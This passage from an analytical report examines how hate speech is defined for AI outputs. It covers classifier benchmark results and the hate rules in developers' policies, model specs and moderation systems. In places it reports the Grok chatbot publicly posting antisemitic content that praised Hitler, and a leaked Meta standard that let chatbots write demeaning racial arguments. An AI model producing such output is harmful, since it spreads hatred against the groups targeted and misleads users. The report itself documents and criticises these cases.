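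The developer is the strongest candidate. xAI wrote the instructions, ran the account and let it publish replies. In its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), xAI said it had since acted to ban hate speech "before Grok posts on X", which suggests that some check before publication had been possible all along. Still, the company looks more like a careless publisher than a hateful author, because nothing in its account indicates that anyone there wanted Grok to praise Hitler.

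Readers had to judge from the content whether xAI or Grok had written the apology, which appeared on Grok's own account. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* concluded that it was probably an official company statement and not generated by Grok.

### Courts and regulators on responsibility

A week after the posts, expert witnesses disagreed about this question before an Australian tribunal, as the Guardian reported in *AI chatbot ‘MechaHitler’ could be making content considered violent extremism* (2025). X was challenging a notice from the country's online safety regulator that asked how the company dealt with terrorist and violent extremist material. Chris Berg, an economist called by X, testified that a language model can't produce such material by itself, because the intent that matters is that of the user who prompts it. Nicolas Suzor,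 a law professor called by the regulator, replied that human influence runs "all the way down" in an AI system and that intent can be found in that influence, including in Musk's efforts to change Grok's answers.

Suzor's point is persuasive about influence but weaker about intent, since people can shape a system without intending a particular result. Berg's position also has a difficulty, because The Guardian reports that he accepted that Grok had shared hate speech content, so he seems to have used the term without first finding a user who intended it.

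German courts have held the operator responsible in cases about false statements. In September 2025, the Regional Court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a post by the Grok account that falsely claimed Campact, a campaign group, receives taxpayers' money, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. heise online's *LG Hamburg* explains that xAI must ensure its AI stops making the claim. In May 2026, a Munich court held that AI-generated search summaries count as the search operator's own statements, as *German Court Holds Search Engines Liable for AI-Generated Errors* (2026) reported.

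These rulings don't carry over directly to hate speech. An injunction stops a statement from spreading, and a court can order one without finding that anybody meant harm. But criminal offenses such as Canada's willful promotion of hatred require proof of a person's state of mind. If xAI's explanation is true, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the company meant to promote hatred of Jews or was practically certain that Grok would do so.

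Much of the recent litigation over Grok concerns images. *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, June 2026) describes a British lawmaker's suit over sexualized images. Musk's company denied liability that November, according to *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026). Two American state attorneys general are also suing (*Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, Scripps News, 2026).

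xAI has sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of generating child sexual abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was at the same time being sued by others who argued that the company was responsible. A court could accept both arguments, because holding the user responsible for a request doesn't excuse the developer for building a system that fulfills it.

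### Reclaimed slurs

Many people treat a slur differently when a member of the target group uses it. Friends in group G may call each other a word that outsiders use to insult them, as a sign of solidarity or to take away some of the word's power. The exception depends on who is speaking, because listeners have reason to believe that the speaker doesn't look down on G and know that the speaker faces the same abuse.

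A model doesn't belong to G, so it can't qualify for the exception in this way. Giving it a persona doesn't help much. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to talk like an old friend from G, and the chatbot greets him with the slur. A user from G might enjoy this. But the chatbot can't check who he is, and someone who despises G could request the same persona to hear the word. The "friend" is a character, and people from G may have had no part in writing it.

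Not every slur in a model's output is hostile. If a novelist asks a chatbot to shorten a conversation between two characters who affectionately use a slur for her own group, the word is still her choice. A filter that deleted it would interfere with how she writes about her community. Such a filter would most affect members of the group, because they are the most likely to use the word in a friendly way.

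Agarwal and colleagues use the distinction between reclaimed and hostile slurs to show how a specification can lose information. If one specification separates the two and another labels both as profanity, nobody can recover the difference from the second set of labels. Annotators can't draw this distinction in model output by asking which group the speaker belongs to, so they have to ask whose words the model is handling and what purpose the slur serves in that exchange. Requests, quotation and fiction complicate these judgments, and a later section considers how to record them.

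### What can replace intent

The simplest substitute for intent is the conventional force of the words, meaning what they ordinarily do when people use them. "Group G are vermin" dehumanizes people whether a bigot, a bored teenager or a model writes it. Courts already read texts in a similar way. In a 2025 case about press reports of old crimes, LG München I, a regional court in Munich, asked how an unbiased and sensible audience would understand a statement from its wording and circumstances. Relying on wording alone misses polite or coded hostility, such as the neighborhood post from the first section, which contains no word that is conventionally an attack.

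The user's request, the earlier messages and any developer instructions supply some of what a reply's wording leaves out. As UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, explains, Australia's rule on online abuse of adults uses the test of whether an ordinary reasonable person would think the poster probably intended serious harm. Someone labeling a chatbot's reply could similarly ask what a reasonable reader would think a person was doing by giving the same reply in the same conversation. This doesn't require any belief about what goes on inside the model, but annotators will still disagree, as they do about what human writers are doing.

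The remaining substitute for intent is foreseeable effect, meaning who is likely to read the text and what it is likely to lead them to think or do. A private reply to one user can do less damage than the same sentence from a bot that posts publicly all day. Developers can judge this well because they know where their systems publish and what has gone wrong before. Annotators usually see only the text, so they mostly have to guess.

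The three substitutes can give different answers:

| Output | Words | Conversation | Foreseeable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Group G are parasites", in answer to a question about apartments | Dehumanizing | Nobody asked about G | Prejudices a reader who wanted housing advice |
| A flyer with accurate theft figures for G, for a user who wants G to leave town | Mild | Helps to drive people out | More hostility in the town |
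| A sample of old propaganda against G, for a history lesson | Dehumanizing | An illustration for teaching | Small, unless someone circulates it alone |

As the flyer and the history lesson show, judging by wording alone can miss hateful text and can also flag text that isn't hateful. For labeling individual texts, it is probably best to start with the words and then adjust the label based on the conversation. Foreseeable effect is more useful for judging a whole product. xAI may not have foreseen any particular post about Hitler, but it could have foreseen that a bot instructed not to worry about giving offense would sometimes repeat the worst of what it read on X.

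## How different definitions change what classifiers find

A classifier learns from labels, and two datasets can give the same label to different kinds of text. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler and Wanner, 2020) found that researchers were using different definitions for equivalent concepts. For example, the organizers of a 2021 hate speech detection competition gave "All poor people are stupid" as an instance of hate speech, because their definition covered social status. HateCheck, a set of test sentences from the same year, defines protected groups by a list of characteristics that includes race, religion and disability but not poverty. Someone who trains a classifier on the competition's labels and tests it by HateCheck's definition will therefore count some answers as mistakes even though they match the competition's definition. Bäumler and colleagues point out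 that such differences make it hard to compare classifiers or to use them on new data.

A user can write a definition of hate speech into a language model's prompt without retraining the model. This avoids the problem only if the model applies that definition instead of one it learned in training.

### Twenty definitions in fourteen parts

Melis and colleagues ran one of the most detailed tests. Thirteen of their 20 definitions came from research, three from social networks and two from official documents, and ChatGPT and Gemini wrote the other two. The researchers broke them down into 14 elements, which they arranged in three layers:

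| Layer | Elements |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Form of communication; target; problematic content; the attributes behind the attack |
| Fuller versions of these | Speech, writing or actions; people thought to belong to the group; kinds of attack, such as threats; a list of attributes |
| Accessory | Effects on society; effects on individuals; exceptions; implicit hate; examples; references to laws |

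The fourth foundational element, the attributes behind the attack, separates hate speech from merely offensive language.

Some accessory elements are rare. In the paper's coding, only Facebook's definition states an exception and only Gemini's mentions implicit hate. The coding seems to have missed a 2017 definition that covers language which "explicitly or implicitly threatens or demeans" people. Even so, most of the definitions leave readers to decide whether a veiled remark counts.

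The researchers then combined elements into 17 new definitions, wording each element the same way every time. If a model's answers change between two of these definitions, the likely reason is the added or removed element, although the difference in prompt length could also affect the answers.

### The definitions as prompts

Melis and colleagues gave these definitions to three fairly small models, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL, and asked for a yes-or-no answer on each text. They used about 3,900 texts from each of three datasets. HateCheck consists of short artificial sentences in 29 categories, 18 hateful and 11 not. Each category tests one ability, such as recognizing a misspelled insult or not flagging a friendly use of a slur. *Learning from the Worst* contains difficult examples that people and a model produced together over several rounds. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains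 real social media comments.

The paper reports macro-F1. For one class of texts, F1 combines correct detections ($TP$), false alarms ($FP$) and misses ($FN$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for non-hateful ones, here on a scale from 0 to 100. About 68% of the texts were hateful, so a model that labeled every text hateful would be right 68% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 41, because its F1 would be 81 for hateful texts and 0 for the rest.

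| Model | Dataset | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best of the 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | HateCheck | 84.82 | 76.72 | 80.14 |
| Llama-3 | Learning from the Worst | 72.07 | 73.86 | 74.24 |
| Llama-3 | Measuring Hate Speech | 75.94 | 74.17 | 74.67 |
| Mistral | HateCheck | 78.57 | 75.10 | 81.69 |
| Mistral | Learning from the Worst | 56.05 | 53.83 | 62.17 |
| Mistral | Measuring Hate Speech | 79.12 | 77.10 | 78.22 |
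| Flan-T5 | HateCheck | 72.18 | 75.95 | 76.29 |
| Flan-T5 | Learning from the Worst | 60.99 | 62.43 | 64.19 |
| Flan-T5 | Measuring Hate Speech | 74.21 | 74.79 | 75.54 |

Adding a dataset's own definition lowered the score in five of the nine rows, with the largest drop for Llama-3 on HateCheck. The researchers suspect that Llama-3 had seen HateCheck in training, which would explain its high score without a definition. Llama-3 also tended to flag harmless texts, and adding a definition made it flag even more.

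Mistral tended to miss hateful texts instead. Its score on *Learning from the Worst* rose from 56.05 to 62.17 with a definition that listed attributes, described the possible effects of hate speech and said that hate can be implicit. When the definition also included an exception for attacks on someone's personality or opinions, the score fell to 57.92.

The last column is optimistic because it reports the best of 17 definitions, chosen after the scores were known. Small differences are also unreliable. Flan-T5 gave the same answer in all three runs of an identical prompt for only about 65% of the *Learning from the Worst* texts. Wording also affects scores. The researchers say the Measuring Hate Speech definition has the same elements as their basic one, yet Llama-3 scored 74.17 with the Measuring Hate Speech definition and 70.72 with the basic one.

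A more basic problem is that macro-F1 measures agreement with the dataset's labels, not with the definition in the prompt. A model that followed a narrow definition perfectly would lose points wherever the annotators had used a broader one. The results are good evidence that definitions change a model's answers, but they don't show which definition is best or how faithfully the models applied any of them.

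### Quoted hate

All three models did worst on counterspeech that quotes a hateful statement in order to condemn it, such as "Saying that group G are vermin is disgraceful." Averaged over the definitions, Llama-3 misclassified 93.75% of these sentences, Flan-T5 about 85% and Mistral about 77%. But the models had no rule for these sentences, because none of the 17 definitions covered quotations.

Dragomir's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, tested definitions that did include such a rule. Llama-3 8B classified only 3% of the quoted counterspeech correctly with a basic definition, 22% with one that excluded references to hate speech, and 34% with one modeled on Reddit's policy. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 47% with the definition that excluded references to hate speech. An explicit rule helped, but both models still got most of these sentences wrong.

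In the same thesis, Llama-3's overall accuracy stayed between 84% and 86% under all seven definitions, but the share of harmless sentences it flagged ranged from 32% to 47%. A definition based on Croatian criminal law had opposite effects on the two models. Llama-3 flagged more harmless sentences than under any other definition, while Qwen missed 18% of the hateful ones, compared with 3% under the Reddit definition.

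Some of Qwen's misses may be correct under the Croatian definition, which covers public incitement to violence or hatred. A sentence expressing disgust at a group doesn't clearly incite anyone. Dragomir scored every answer against HateCheck's fixed labels, so a model that correctly applied the narrower law would appear to have missed hate speech.

An older study suggests that larger models make better use of such rules. In *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) added the rules behind HateCheck and three other test suites to prompts for seven models. On average, the rules lowered scores for the smaller Flan-T5 models and raised them for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

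### Results from newer models

The models that Melis and colleagues tested are small and now old. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent models built for cheap, large-scale use on HateCheck: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four exceeded 95% balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones. MiniMax misclassified 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate to challenge it, or about 16%. Quoted hate is still a weakness, but a much smaller one than the 2025 results suggested.

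Wang and Song also compared 421 sentence templates in which only the target group changed. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about six other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations often described hostility to women as personal dislike.

HateCheck's definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding the definition to the prompt didn't reduce the gap by a statistically significant amount for either model. It shrank to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points when the definition was in the prompt. For some of these misses, Hy4's explanation was that immigrants weren't on the list.

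Some of the gap for women may come from the test itself. "Woman" is the ordinary word for an adult female, so its use in a threat to murder "that woman" reveals little about why the speaker is angry. People more often mention that someone is trans or Muslim because they think it matters, so the same threat with one of those words suggests a motive. This can't explain the whole gap, since the models also failed to flag statements of disdain that used the plural "women".

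In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of fixed labels by comparing each model's answers only with its own other answers. They had Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 annotate the same 600 comments using four published definitions of hate speech. As a control, they paraphrased a definition without changing its rules.

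| Model | Labels changed by a new definition | Labels changed by a paraphrase | Comments labeled hateful, by definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 1.6% | 0.3% to 2.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.2% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 0.7% to 3.3% |

A new definition changed about twice as many labels as a paraphrase, so the models responded to the rules. Competing definitions of "protest" changed far more labels (40% to 47%), but the researchers had deliberately included borderline protests, whereas they drew the hate speech comments at random, and most of those weren't hateful under any definition. The last column matters more for estimating how common hate speech is. Gemma found about two hateful comments under one definition and 17 under another, so the estimate depends heavily on the definition even though few individual labels changed.

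Other work gives reason to doubt that models fully separate criteria. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on judging texts for offensive wording, harmful intent or usable instructions, one criterion at a time. The models often gave the same verdict when two criteria called for different ones. On one set of online comments, GPT-5.2 identified 94% of those with offensive wording but only 33% of those with harmful intent. The answers counted as correct came from GPT-4.1's ratings and fixed cutoffs, so some of the apparent errors may be GPT-4.1's mistakes.

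A model's prior concept of toxicity may explain part of this. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) prompted nine mostly older models to describe toxicity in their own words. Models whose description was closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately. Adding definitions or examples to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models had made without them. When the prompt included a definition meant for a different dataset, the models' labels shifted but their reported confidence stayed the same, so a user who pasted in the wrong policy would not be able to tell from the confidence scores.

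### Disagreement among moderation systems

Many companies use a ready-made moderation system, and by choosing one they in effect choose a definition. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven of these systems on over 1.3 million artificial sentences. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, one of 55 hateful phrases and sometimes a call to act. They added neutral and positive sentences to check for false alarms.

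The systems were the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and four general models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores also varied by the kind of group:

| Kind of group | Average score | Standard deviation |
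|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Race | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Gender | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Religion | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Disability | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Migration status | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Class | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Ideology | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Education | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Sentences about "woke people" received an average score of 0.94 from Mistral's service and 0.42 from OpenAI's. For sentences about Christians, the average ranged from 0.97 to 0.59. The systems also differed on praise for hateful groups. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at about 0.02. A journalist or historian might therefore find that one service blocks nearly any mention of white nationalists while another allows open praise of them.

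Fasching and Lelkes treat the differences between groups as evidence of unequal protection, which is only partly convincing. They deliberately gave the general models no definition, and many definitions exclude education and ideology, so low scores for insults based on either could be correct. Their names for some groups included slurs, which probably raised the averages for race and sexual orientation. The scores also measure different things, since Perspective rates toxicity and the moderation services report their confidence that a text breaks a rule. Comparing the systems' final decisions is more convincing. OpenAI's service appeared to flag texts above a score of about 0.40, and Mistral's above about 0.63.

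### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

The studies above mostly treat one label as correct for each text. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues explain in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) that this is a choice. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one reading of the concept and put their own opinions aside, whereas under descriptive guidelines they give their own opinions and the dataset records how those vary.

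If two people disagree under prescriptive guidelines, one of them has made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear. Under descriptive guidelines, both can be right, because each has accurately reported a view. A moderator who must enforce one rule needs prescriptive labels, but a researcher who wants to know whether women and men find the same remarks hateful needs descriptive ones, because a long rulebook would hide any difference between their views.

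Reducing the ratings in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to one label per comment can hide differences in how people judged the comments. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), 11,143 annotators rated the corpus's 50,070 comments on ten items, including respect, insult, dehumanization and violence. Melis and colleagues needed a yes or no for each comment, which is reasonable for testing a classifier. But a comment that everyone finds mildly insulting could get the same label as one that a few people find terrifying.

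Problems arise when a project mixes the two approaches. Suppose annotators receive a vague definition and fill the gaps with their own opinions, and the project records the majority view as the correct answer. When a model's label differs from that answer, nobody can tell whether the model misapplied the definition or matched the minority's opinion.

### Three causes of disagreement

Two annotators may disagree about the post "Followers of religion R shouldn't be running our schools" because one counts any call for exclusion as hate speech and the other requires incitement to violence. Both could be applying their definitions correctly, so more training wouldn't resolve the disagreement. They need to agree on a definition or report their results separately.

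Two annotators may also disagree because the definition they share is too vague. If it mentions "calls for exclusion", one may think this includes keeping people out of a job, while the other thinks it means driving them out of the community. A clearer rule would fix this. Bäumler and colleagues likewise argue that precise definitions leave less to individual interpretation.

Finally, the annotators may agree that barring people from jobs counts and still disagree about the post. One reads it as a demand to dismiss every headteacher who follows R, and the other as an objection to religious control of public schools. People's backgrounds can affect such readings. The Gab Hate Corpus suggests that detailed rules probably don't remove all such disagreement.

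Researchers can partly separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If annotators with the same definition still disagree, different definitions can't be the reason. If agreement rises after someone clarifies a clause, the old wording was probably too vague. If annotators explain the rule the same way but still read the post differently, they probably differ in judgment.

With models, researchers also have to rule out error. Flan-T5's answers to identical prompts change because of randomness, not competing views of hate speech. Hy4 applied one definition inconsistently when it classified contempt for women as personal but the same contempt for trans people as hateful.

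A more precise definition can also increase agreement among annotators without improving their labels. A rule that every comparison of a group to an animal is hateful would be easy to apply consistently, but it would require annotators to flag a post praising a group for fighting like lions.

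## How AI developers and safety benchmarks define hateful output

AI companies define hateful text for several purposes, and the definitions can differ even within one company. For example, if a user asks a chatbot for a calm article arguing that group G is naturally inferior, the company's usage policy determines whether the user broke its rules by asking, and its rules for the model determine whether the chatbot should write the article. If it does, a classifier may then assess the text using another definition.

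### What users may do

The usage policies cover hate only briefly. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, mention it only in a ban on "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". They also forbid threats, intimidation, harassment and defamation, but name no target groups. The calm article contains no threats, so requesting it probably doesn't break the policy, unless OpenAI treats the article as harassing or defaming a whole group.

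Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers more. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. The policy forbids users to incite or promote "hateful behavior", a term it doesn't define, and to engage in or promote discrimination based on protected attributes. It also forbids conspiratorial narratives "meant to target a specific group", which would cover much Holocaust denial. The article about G would break the discrimination rule if it argued for treating G worse. If it claimed only that G is inferior, whether it broke the policy would depend on what "hateful behavior" means.

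Anthropic has changed this wording several times. It once told users not to encourage "hate speech", a term the current policy doesn't use. Another earlier version ended its list of protected attributes with a catch-all for other identifying traits. The current list has no catch-all but adds caste and disability. A request for a leaflet urging shops to turn away homeless people could have fallen under the catch-all. It is harder to fit under the current list because, although the word "including" leaves the list open, the list covers only "protected" attributes.

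Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that facilitates "hatred or hate speech" but defines neither term. Google does define hate speech in its *Content and Abuse Program Policy*, which governs what people post on a forum for AI developers, but the generative AI policy doesn't adopt that definition.

The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, has no clause on hate. The policy, effective August 14, forbids illegal content, defamation and the promotion of critical harm to human life. Whether a user may request the article about G therefore depends mostly on the law where the user lives. Grok's public posts face a stricter rule. The social network X prohibits attacks on people over characteristics such as race and religion, so a sentence that a user may request in a private chat could break a rule when Grok posts it on X. The Daily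 Beast's *X Suspends Its Own Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again* reported that X once suspended Grok's account for about 20 minutes.

A short policy has some advantages for the company, which uses it mainly to warn or suspend customers. A detailed definition would help people who want to stay just inside the rules. But customers who run a history archive or a comedy app need to know what they may do, and they can learn very little from the phrase "hateful behavior." Researchers would also find these policies hard to use as labeling guides, since many clauses concern what a user does with a text rather than what it contains.

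### What the model may write

Rules for the model have to be more specific because they concern particular replies. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) covered in July 2024, tell Gemini to avoid three kinds of text that bear on hate:

- calls to attack, injure or kill individuals or a group
- statements that dehumanize people, or advocate discrimination against them, over a "legally protected characteristic"
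- suggestions that protected groups are "less than human or inferior"

The third item clearly covers the calm article about G. Its example of "malicious comparisons to animals" doesn't rule out flattering ones. The phrase "legally protected" is harder to apply, because Google doesn't specify a country. For instance, caste is a protected ground in Indian law, but most American discrimination laws don't name it. The rule against calls to violence doesn't have this problem because it covers any group.

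The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits the assistant from producing hateful content targeting protected groups, including "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes". The list of groups covers race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, and ends with "etc." OpenAI gives the rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers who build products on the model can override it.

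The Spec defines the rule largely through examples. The assistant should refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps or to write taunts about a schoolmate for being gay. If a user asks for a roommate advertisement that says "no white people", the assistant should write the advertisement without those words. The rule therefore protects majorities as well as minorities. The assistant may, however, write "no parents". That request is harder to judge under Google's wording, because US housing law protects families with children in most rentals, though a federal appeals court has held that the law doesn't cover the choice of a roommate.

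Insults unrelated to a protected characteristic fall under a separate, weaker rule that lets users consent to being insulted. For example, a model may write a roast of a short, balding professor who asks for one. Separating the rules this way matches the distinction between offensive language and hate-based rhetoric.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update in August, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the guidance now follows five core values and relies more on the model's judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, but complained that many new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. It is reasonable to judge the hate examples by whether they help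 with difficult cases too. Few people need help with the camps example, but the roommate advertisements show where OpenAI draws a line that readers might not have guessed.

The table compares these rules. None of them grades hateful text by severity.

| Rule | Target groups | Hateful acts | Intent | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for users | None listed | Hate-based violence | Not mentioned | None for hate |
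| Anthropic, for users | Race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste, disability | Inciting hateful behavior, promoting discrimination | Only for conspiracy narratives | None for hate |
| Google, for users | None listed | Facilitating hatred or hate speech | Not mentioned | Education, documentary, science, art, public benefit |
| SpaceXSI, for users | None listed | None named | Not mentioned | None for hate |
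| Google, for Gemini | Legally protected characteristics | Dehumanizing, calling inferior, advocating discrimination | "Malicious" attacks and comparisons | Education, documentary, science, art |
| OpenAI, for its models (2025) | Race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, "etc." | Slurs, insults, demeaning or dehumanizing language | Not mentioned | Critical, analytical or educational use; translating or classifying a user's text |

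These statements describe what companies want, but a model may not comply. Google concedes that Gemini will sometimes break its guidelines, partly because there are limitless ways to use it. *SpecEval* (2025) addresses how to measure whether models follow the specifications their developers publish.

### Quotation, fiction and translation

OpenAI's exemption for quoting hate allows the model to depict hateful content "from an objective point of view" in a critical, analytical or educational context. One of the Spec's examples shows the limits of this exemption. A user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, with an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved reply quotes one line, identifies it as propaganda and explains that it dehumanizes people. The rejected reply quotes the same line, dates it to the 1930s and calls it a common slogan of the time.

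The rejected reply gives the quotation a historical setting, so its fault must be the missing criticism. Faulting it for that makes sense here, since the user asked for an explanation and didn't get one, but requiring criticism in every case would be too strict. A teacher might want a worksheet that reproduces a propaganda poster with its date and origin and leaves the criticism to the pupils. Such an "objective" presentation neither endorses nor condemns the poster.

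Including criticism of hateful content doesn't always make it acceptable to produce. When a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to a terrorist group, the assistant may explain how such pamphlets work but may not write one, even with a disclaimer. The reason seems to be that a recruiter could delete the disclaimer and use the pamphlet, but would have little use for a quoted line with commentary.

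The rules are less clear about fiction. The Spec's rule on erotica and gore makes an exception for artistic contexts, but its rule on hate mentions only critical, analytical and educational ones. A novelist who wants a convincing speech for a racist politician therefore depends on the model treating the novel as critical. Google's policy explicitly lists artistic purposes, but only as something Google "may" take into account for users. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described the exceptions as covering journalism too, though that word doesn't appear in the policy itself.

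OpenAI's most useful exemption for researchers covers text that the user supplies. The model may translate, summarize or classify such text even if the result would otherwise break the rules on sensitive content, and OpenAI lists content moderation and annotation as legitimate uses. OpenAI argues that the model adds little risk because the user already has the text and could process it with other tools. This argument is convincing for classification but less so for translation, because a good translation of a hateful leaflet can bring it to readers who couldn't have understood the original.

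The exemption doesn't cover new material. A researcher may ask the model to label 500 hateful sentences but not to write 500 more for testing a classifier, and the Spec rules out a "good cause" exception for research. This makes it harder to build test sets such as HateCheck, which need many invented hateful sentences. But a chatbot can't easily distinguish a researcher from someone who wants to post the sentences as insults.

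Anthropic's rules on surveillance and censorship permit content moderation but forbid using Claude to identify content for a government to censor. A social network could therefore use Claude to find posts that break its own hate rules, but a government ministry that used it to find posts to suppress under a hate speech law might be violating the policy.

### Meta's rules for people and for chatbots

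Meta has published much more detailed rules than these companies, but those rules govern what people post on its platforms. In January 2025 it renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful conduct" and relaxed it. The earlier policy defined an attack as dehumanizing speech, "statements of inferiority", contempt or disgust, cursing, or calls for exclusion or segregation. The corresponding passage now omits statements of inferiority and refers to "serious insults" and "allegations of serious immorality or criminality". Many claims that a group is inferior would presumably still count as serious insults, but a moderator now has to judge how serious they are.

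The new policy also explicitly allows users to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta argued that these subjects are part of political and religious debate, and that people should be able to post what politicians can say in Congress. That is a good argument for allowing disputes over, say, who may serve in the army, but a weaker one for allowing users to call people mentally ill, since they can argue for almost any policy on gender without doing so. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, criticized the company in April 2025 for making the changes hastily.

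Meta's rules for its chatbots became public only through a leak, when Reuters reported in August 2025 on an internal document of more than 200 pages. The rules prohibited hate speech but allowed statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. In one example, a chatbot could, on request, write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, but could not use dehumanizing language about them.

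Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed passages that had allowed romantic conversations with children and called them mistaken. But its spokesman said the company had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. Meta also declined to share the updated document, so outsiders could not check the wording of any later rule on demeaning text.

The exception has some merit, because the user asks for the paragraph, which makes the chatbot more like a writing tool than a speaker, and some users will want an example of a racist argument in order to answer it. But OpenAI's approach serves those users better, because the model can describe the argument and explain what is wrong with it. Under the exception as Reuters described it, the user didn't need to give any such purpose, and the chatbot could supply a paragraph ready to post.

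The distinction between demeaning and dehumanizing text also fits poorly with other definitions. The Gab manual's dignity label covers both, and Google's guidelines for Gemini treat "less than human" and "inferior" alike. Facebook might have removed the paragraph as a serious insult if a person had posted it there.

Meta's rules for posts are hard to apply to chatbots because one exception depends on the speaker's intention. People may share slurs or someone else's hateful words to condemn them, but only when that intention is clear.

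### Labels for classifiers and benchmarks

A classifier's categories determine which text counts as hateful, and the developer decides separately whether to block that text, send it to a reviewer or only record it.

OpenAI's moderation service, for example, has a category for text that expresses or encourages hatred of people because of their caste, race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability, gender or sexual orientation. A second category covers hateful text that also threatens violence or serious harm. Hostility toward groups not defined by these traits, such as chess players, counts as harassment. The service's list of traits is longer and more definite than the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, and the usage policies have no list. The service would probably flag the calm article about G, though the user who requested it may not have broken any rule.

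Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety grades hateful text by severity. As Microsoft has documented it, the system scores text from 0 to 7 and by default reports four levels:

| Level | Typical text about an identity group |
|---|---|
| Safe | Mentions hate in journalism, science or another professional context |
| Low | Prejudiced or stereotyping views; milder depictions in fiction |
| Medium | Insulting, mocking or demeaning language |
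| High | Endorsement or promotion of severe harm |

The scale builds some exemptions into the score. A news report about a racist attack should be rated "safe", while a mild scene in a novel may be rated "low", so a developer who blocks everything above "safe" will also block some fiction. Because the score combines severity with setting, a text rated "low" could be a sincere stereotype or a fictional character's insult, and a developer can't tell which from the rating alone. The category includes personal appearance and body size, which few of the other lists mention.

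Meta shortened the hate category in Llama Guard, its family of open classifiers, and dropped the exemptions. BerriAI's *llamaguard prompt* reproduces an early policy with two lists. The "should not" list covers demeaning sentiments, slurs, insults and encouragement of discrimination based on characteristics such as race, religion, gender identity or disability. The "can" list allows the model to provide information about discrimination and discuss hate. In Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, the category is only one sentence, covering responses that "demean or dehumanize" people because of sensitive personal characteristics.

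The classifier's category covers text that demeans people, so it should flag a paragraph claiming that one race is less intelligent than another, which Meta's chatbot standards permitted. Both the category and the standards could be useful to Meta, since the classifier is a product that other developers can adapt. But if Meta had used the category to evaluate its chatbots, it would have counted some replies as failures even though they followed its own standards.

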